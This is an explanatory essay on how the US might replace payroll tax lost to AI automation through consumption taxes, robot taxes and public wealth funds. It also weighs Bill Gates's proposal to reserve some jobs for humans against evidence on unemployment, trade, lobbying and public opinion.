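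The base of a consumption tax would better withstand a shift of income from workers to owners, because people spend money whether it comes from wages, dividends or the sale of shares. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. Under a 37.5% consumption tax, someone with $137,500 in savings can buy $100,000 worth of goods, the same as if the government had taken about 27% of the savings.

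The 37.5% figure is Korinek and Lockwood's rough estimate of the consumption tax rate that could replace every tax in the United States. Replacing only the $173 billion loss would take a much lower rate, just under 1% if the tax covered everything people buy. Real value-added taxes leave out a lot, such as much of health care and education, and they lower receipts from other taxes, so the rate would have to be higher. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that a 5% value-added tax on a broad base would raise more than $3 trillion over ten years, which implies that a rate of 2.5% to 3% would cover the loss.

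A consumption tax would take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend nearly all they earn. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with spending, or compensating poor people through benefits. Many retirees could also fairly object to being taxed twice, first on the income they saved and again when they spend it.

A bigger weakness for Gates's aims is that a consumption tax by itself gives employers no reason to choose a person over a machine. If it replaced part of FICA, it would narrow the gap between the taxes on workers and machines by moving some of the tax from wages to existing wealth and rents. The gap would remain if Congress added the consumption tax to current taxes.

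Korinek and Lockwood would leave business robots untaxed for now, but they acknowledge that a robot tax might slow job losses by changing what developers build. Research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggests that taxing technology that replaces workers would give developers a reason to build tools that make workers more productive. Over time, this could matter more than adding a dollar or two to the hourly cost of today's robots. Ending expensing would have a similar but weaker effect, because it makes all equipment more expensive, including equipment that helps workers. The effect disappears once human work has lost most of its value.

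### Giving the public a share of AI companies

A public wealth fund would give people income from AI. The government would buy or receive shares and pay out the returns, much as Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. OpenAI's paper proposes a fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the initial money. According to The Decoder, OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out the financing details.

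Those details determine whether the fund is worth having. If it paid out 4% of its assets a year, it would need about $4.3 trillion to cover the $173 billion loss, roughly 1.7 times the combined Social Security reserves at the end of 2025. Saving the entire $2 trillion from ending expensing would take a decade, and the fund would then produce only about $80 billion a year. Borrowing the money would be quicker, but taxpayers would bear the loss if shares fell.

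Korinek and Lockwood favor public funds mainly as insurance, because the returns would rise just as payroll tax revenue fell if AI transformed the economy. If AI disappointed, the returns would be modest, but so would the damage to wages. The insurance argument makes sense, but share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect from AI, so a fund that bought shares at market prices would get an unusually high return only if AI companies did better than expected. The fund would do better if the companies donated shares, which amounts to a tax on their current owners.

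A fund also creates a conflict of interest for the government, because stricter safety rules or tougher competition policy could lower the value of the shares that pay for everyone's dividend.

### What AI companies propose

OpenAI's paper covers nearly every option in the table without choosing among them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI suggests higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and says governments could explore "taxes related to automated labor". The changes are meant to keep programs such as Social Security funded. OpenAI also proposes safety nets that expand automatically and trials of a 32-hour workweek. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point, not a prescription.

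Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a more specific suggestion to Axios in May 2025. He said that perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models should go to the government for redistribution, and acknowledged that this wasn't in his economic interest. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued for progressive taxation, which could apply to everyone or to AI companies in particular. He warned billionaires that they would get a badly designed tax if they didn't support a well-designed one.

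Both men would pay some of these taxes, which gives their support some weight. But a 3% tax is small compared with what Gates told Klein he wanted. In the first year of the call center example, it would replace about 5% of the lost FICA, and the AI company could pass much of the tax on to its customers. A modest tax could also help the industry head off a heavier one. OpenAI and its investors would benefit more directly from a fund that bought shares in AI companies. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, has argued that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, and Fortune (2026) finds that OpenAI's paper closely echoes his reasoning.

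Others in the debate have less obvious interests. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said he favored taxes but that his remedies would differ from Gates's. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into his work with Lockwood. Gates wrote in August that it was great for AI companies to propose solutions, but that nobody should expect them to lead.

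### How far the money would go

Congress could end expensing and use the money to top up the trust funds and pay for two years of wage insurance. If the displaced 10% all found new work at 15% less pay, FICA receipts would be about $33 billion a year lower by the tenth year. Wage insurance covering half the pay cut would cost about $16 billion a year. Ending expensing would raise an average of $200 billion a year, enough to cover both with plenty left for retraining.

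If the displaced 10% never worked again, replacing the lost FICA would take $173 billion of that money. The remaining $27 billion would provide about $1,300 a year for each of 21 million people. Congress would also need a consumption tax or much higher taxes on profits. A FICA charge on machines would not be enough by itself either, since it would replace only the payroll tax, not the wages.

None of these measures would keep the $20-an-hour worker in the job. Gates accepts that his tax isn't economically efficient, as GeekWire reported, and he thinks "a little inefficiency" is worth accepting to keep people employed. But to keep this worker employed, the government would have to pay the difference in cost, tax the robot far more heavily than Gates proposes, or forbid the replacement.

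## Should society hold back automation that saves money?

Society has good reason to hold back some automation that saves money, but probably much less than Gates has considered. The case is strongest where the people who lose their jobs would not work again, and where a customer or patient needs contact with another person. It is weak when the goal is to protect jobs across the whole economy.

Gates told Klein that a lower price for AI "doesn't mean society has to do that". Together with his August essay, the remark amounts to an argument in four steps:

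1. Work is worth more to people than the pay and the output it brings.
2. An employer choosing between a worker and a machine doesn't count that extra worth.
3. AI will make the country rich enough to afford some inefficiency.
4. Voters may therefore choose to keep people in jobs that a machine could do for less.

### What people lose besides pay

In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, Gates calls employment a key source of "dignity and social connection" as well as income. In a passage that Pringle quotes, he says critics of his tax are "not considering the broader value of work for individuals and society".

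Research on layoffs supports Gates. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania employment records from the 1970s and 1980s with later death records. Among men who lost long-held jobs, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. Gates also mentions research linking factory closures with opioid deaths. In one such study, Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) found that five years after a car assembly plant closed, opioid overdose death rates were about 85% higher than in manufacturing counties where plants stayed open.

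Lost income explains some of this damage. In the Pennsylvania data, men whose earnings fell further also had larger increases in mortality. If lost income explained all of it, the government could compensate the workers and let companies automate.

Lost income doesn't seem to explain all the harm of unemployment. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed working-age men in Germany and found that unemployment reduced their life satisfaction by much more than lost income could account for. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received the same amount in cash without working, and a comparison group received neither. Work improved people's well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of those employed were willing to continue for a while without pay. A refugee camp offers few other ways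 to fill the day, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

In another German study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although they still had no job. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from being out of work at an age when others expect you to have a job. That harm could fade if AI left many people out of work, or if the government let older workers retire early.

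None of these studies covers a job that survives only because the law stops a machine from doing it. A worker who knows this about their job might get less dignity from it, but would still have the pay and the company of colleagues.

### What the employer's saving leaves out

Wages already reflect part of what work means to people. Someone who loves a job will often do it for less, which makes them cheaper to employ relative to a machine. But wages don't reflect the harm to a factory's neighbors when it closes, and they can predict poorly what a displaced worker will do next.

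In Gates's example of a $20-an-hour worker replaced by a $10-an-hour robot, the employer saves $11.53 an hour whatever happens to the worker. The country as a whole gains only if the replaced worker's time is worth more than the $10 an hour the robot costs.

| What the worker does next | Value of an hour of the worker's time | Country's gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a job that pays 15% less | $17 | $7 |
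| Retires and enjoys the free time | $10 | $0 |
| Looks for work without success | $4 | −$6 |

The table uses illustrative values of free time, assumes that the robot's price covers only the cost of making and running it, and leaves out any damage to health. Still, it shows how a replacement that profits the employer can make the country poorer. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, companies also ignore the difficulty displaced workers have in borrowing while they look for work.

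This is the best economic defense of Gates's concern for a 55-year-old construction worker who can't realistically start again, but it's a much weaker case for protecting a 25-year-old with other options. It also weakens as machines improve. If the robot cost $2 an hour, the country would gain from replacing the worker even in the last row of the table.

### How much inefficiency is affordable?

Keeping the worker costs the employer about $24,000 a year more than using the robot. For one million such workers, the extra cost would be $24 billion a year, less than 0.1% of the US economy. That is plausibly the "little inefficiency" Gates has in mind. For 40% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, a share he has discussed, the extra cost would be about $1.5 trillion, or 5% of the economy. Most of that money would go to workers as wages, so it isn't all waste, but customers and business owners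 would have to pay it.

Faster innovation makes the country richer, but it also makes each protected job more expensive to keep. With a $2 robot, the extra cost per worker would rise from $24,000 to about $41,000 a year. Some of the new wealth is also supposed to come from replacing the workers whose jobs society would be protecting.

### Human Reserved

Gates's idea of Human Reserved work goes further than his proposed FICA tax on robots, because an employer could pay the tax and automate anyway, while a reserved job would have to stay with a person. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) explains his comparison with a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to because they value the land more as it is.

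The idea came partly from the caregivers who looked after Gates's father around the clock in the later stages of Alzheimer's. Gates wrote that "no robot could or should have done it". He also thinks a robot shouldn't tell a patient about an incurable disease, even though it would be technically possible. In his interview with Axios, he added childcare and jury service.

Gates told Axios about two ways to hold back automation. One is to reserve a job for people permanently, so that "forever this job is done by humans". The other would temporarily protect people who can't realistically change careers, such as manufacturing workers in their last years of employment. He would also phase AI into some occupations over years or decades. He wouldn't ban AI completely in education and health care, where workers could use it to do more.

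The usual reason for keeping a person in charge of AI is that AI makes mistakes. Redmond Channel Partner points out that this reason disappears if the machine becomes more reliable than the person. Gates's reason for the permanent form would still apply, but to fewer tasks. If an AI diagnosed cancer more accurately than doctors, reserving diagnosis for people would lead to more deaths, while having a doctor tell the patient the result would take a few minutes of the doctor's time.

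People can already pay extra for service from a person, so a rule limiting automation is useful mainly when they aren't the ones choosing. A hospital, insurer or nursing home may pick the machine on a patient's behalf. Competition can also take the choice away from employers, because a company that keeps its staff may lose customers to one that automates. In *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit*, Weise reports that Gates told the New York Times that companies were simply responding to market incentives, which might conflict with what was best for society. A legal right to speak to a person might be enough for patients, and it would leave others free to choose the machine.

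Early retirement is a serious alternative to the temporary form. The $24,000 a year that the employer saves by using the robot would fund a pension worth about 58% of the worker's old wage. The German research on retirement suggests that this would leave people much better off than unemployment. The employer could also start using the robot at once. Early retirement would suit a 62-year-old better than a 55-year-old, who might want to work for ten more years.

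Gates did give the reported 40% figure, but as an upper limit rather than a forecast or a target. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form" of the idea, he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs for people at first, and added, "that's as high as I can get". Even that would leave most current work open to machines. GeekWire reports that he had worked through ways to reach that share with Anthropic's Claude, using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work. If people kept 40% of today's working hours and shared them equally, a 40-hour week would become 16 hours.

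### Higher prices and too few caregivers

Customers would pay higher prices for work reserved for humans, and those who couldn't afford it might go without. Etzioni, who proposes taxing labor and capital equally instead, makes this objection about care work in his GeekWire reply to Gates. He calls Human Reserved Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one".

According to federal figures Etzioni cites, home health and personal care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, with about 765,000 openings projected annually through 2034. About a third of home care aides are immigrants, so stricter immigration enforcement could reduce the supply of aides. He argues that if the law reserved care work for humans without adding workers, the richest families would outbid everyone else for them.

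The number of openings overstates the shortage because it includes vacancies left by departing workers as well as new jobs. But aides' pay supports Etzioni's point. A full-time aide at the median earns about $16.80 an hour, so care around the clock would cost roughly $147,000 a year in wages alone. Few families could afford the care Gates's father had, with or without a ban on robots. Gates conceded to the New York Times that his wealth might make him a flawed messenger.

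Displaced workers could fill some of these jobs, as Gates hoped in 2017 and Etzioni proposed in WIRED at about the same time. But someone who left a $50,000 job for the median aide's pay would earn 30% less. Etzioni would raise pay with public money and use machines for the hours that no aide covers. He gives the example of Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone on the coast of Washington state. Her AI companion, ElliQ, talks with her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. Etzioni sits on ElliQ's board, so he has an interest in this answer, but he is right that without a machine, people like Worrell would have nobody with them for many hours of the day.

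Etzioni accepts reserving jobs for people when human contact is the purpose of the work. He rejects a worker's lack of other options as a reason to protect a job, since protection only delays the loss and makes the service more expensive in the meantime. A delay can still be worth the expense if it lets a worker reach retirement or train for another job.

### Countries that keep automating

Gates would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he doesn't expect one. A country that alone reserved jobs for people could therefore lose business to other countries.

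How much a country lost by holding back automation would depend on whether customers could buy the work from abroad. A country can't import jury service, and few parents could use childcare abroad. Countries could make different choices about this kind of work without undercutting each other, and The National reports that Gates expects them to choose differently. Some might insist on human care for the elderly, while Japan, which has too few young workers, might welcome care robots.

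Call centers are different because their work can move abroad. By year five of the earlier example, a call handled by AI costs about $1.30, while the original 100 agents would cost the company about $5.31 a call, including rent and other purchases. If Congress reserved those jobs for people, American businesses could send their calls to an automated center in another country. Congress would then have to restrict imports of the service too, and every American business that uses a call center would pay more than its foreign rivals.

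The same problem affects software engineering and paralegal work, which Gates expects AI to reach early, and manufacturing, his own example of a job that might need temporary protection. Human Reserved would therefore work best for personal services and worst for many of the jobs he is most worried about. A tax is easier to reconcile with trade if Congress can also charge it on imports.

### Who would write the rules?

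Gates leaves open who would choose the reserved jobs and how the government would stop companies from cheating. He wants elected officials, workers, educators and community leaders to settle such questions in public.

The most likely problem is that well-organized professions would win protection for themselves. Each lawyer would gain a lot from a rule that only humans may give legal advice, while each client would lose a little, so lawyers would lobby much harder. Professional licensing is a precedent. A 2015 White House report found that more than a quarter of US workers needed a license to do their jobs. It also found that licensing raised prices, and that most studies showed no improvement in quality or safety. Call center agents and home care aides, who have far less influence, might get no protection.

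In a small example of the law keeping work for employees, New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949. According to the usual account, established stations pushed for the ban after a cheaper self-service rival opened. The ban has remained in place for decades since that dispute ended.

Congress could limit this risk by protecting current workers rather than the occupation itself. The protection would then end as those workers retired, so a profession couldn't use it to keep out competition forever. If Congress reserved a job for humans indefinitely, it could require a new vote every ten years or so. Neither rule would prevent lobbying, but both would make mistakes easier to undo.

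### Could Gates be wrong about jobs?

Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, argues that people who "invent the future" generally fail to predict the effects of their inventions. He accepts that AI is disruptive but not that it will cause mass unemployment. He notes that between 1910 and 1930, the labor needed to build a car fell nearly fourfold and the labor needed to make a ton of steel fell sevenfold. President Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the 1960s, but the feared job losses didn't arrive.

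Mills also credits the economist David Autor with showing that about 60% of the job categories that existed around 1950 have disappeared. Autor's well-known finding is slightly different. He found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs in categories that didn't exist in 1940. This finding supports Mills's main point because it shows how much new work appeared.

Gates answers that earlier machines left human thinking scarce and valuable, and AI may not. History can't settle that disagreement, because no earlier machine could do so much mental work. Gates has also recently underestimated AI. He told Weise that it had improved far more than he expected and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was in a meaningful sense better at coding than he was.

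Some economists who doubt his forecast still want the government to prepare. Kathryn Anne Edwards, who specializes in labor economics, doesn't fear that AI will leave a whole class of Americans idle for good, but she thinks the safety net needs repair, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. Wage insurance suits this uncertainty because it costs little if few people lose their jobs. A permanent ban on machines is harder to justify on a forecast, since it would also block uses that turned out to create work.

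### What Americans want

Most Americans share Gates's expectation about jobs. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71% of adults said AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. The survey covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. In the full results, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

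A survey by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy found that Americans expect robots to start taking jobs within five years, but not their own (Capelouto, 2026, *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*).

Several polls cover taxes similar to the one Gates proposes. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a poll on taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and using the money for an unemployment fund. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked about taxing AI companies to pay for various programs. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could pick as many policies as they liked from a list.

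| Poll | Tax and use of the money | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams | Companies that replace workers; unemployment fund | 69% of workers |
| Data for Progress | AI companies; job training | 74% of voters |
| Data for Progress | AI companies; universal basic income | 59% of voters |
| Verasight | AI companies and data centers; a payment to all Americans | 39.9% of adults |

The tax on companies that replace workers is the closest to Gates's proposal. It had 69% support but was the least popular option in its poll. Data for Progress's results suggest that people care a good deal about where the money goes. Verasight's figure is lower partly because its respondents had to pick the tax from a list, but no other policy on the list was more popular. Only 17.7% wanted to ban AI, and 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing.

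These questions included what the taxes would pay for but not that prices might rise, so support could fall in a real campaign. None of them was about reserving jobs for people. The closest result is from a March 2026 Ipsos poll, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), in which almost 75% of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. But in a CBS News poll, majorities in every age group doubted that government policy would ensure that people and companies use AI appropriately.
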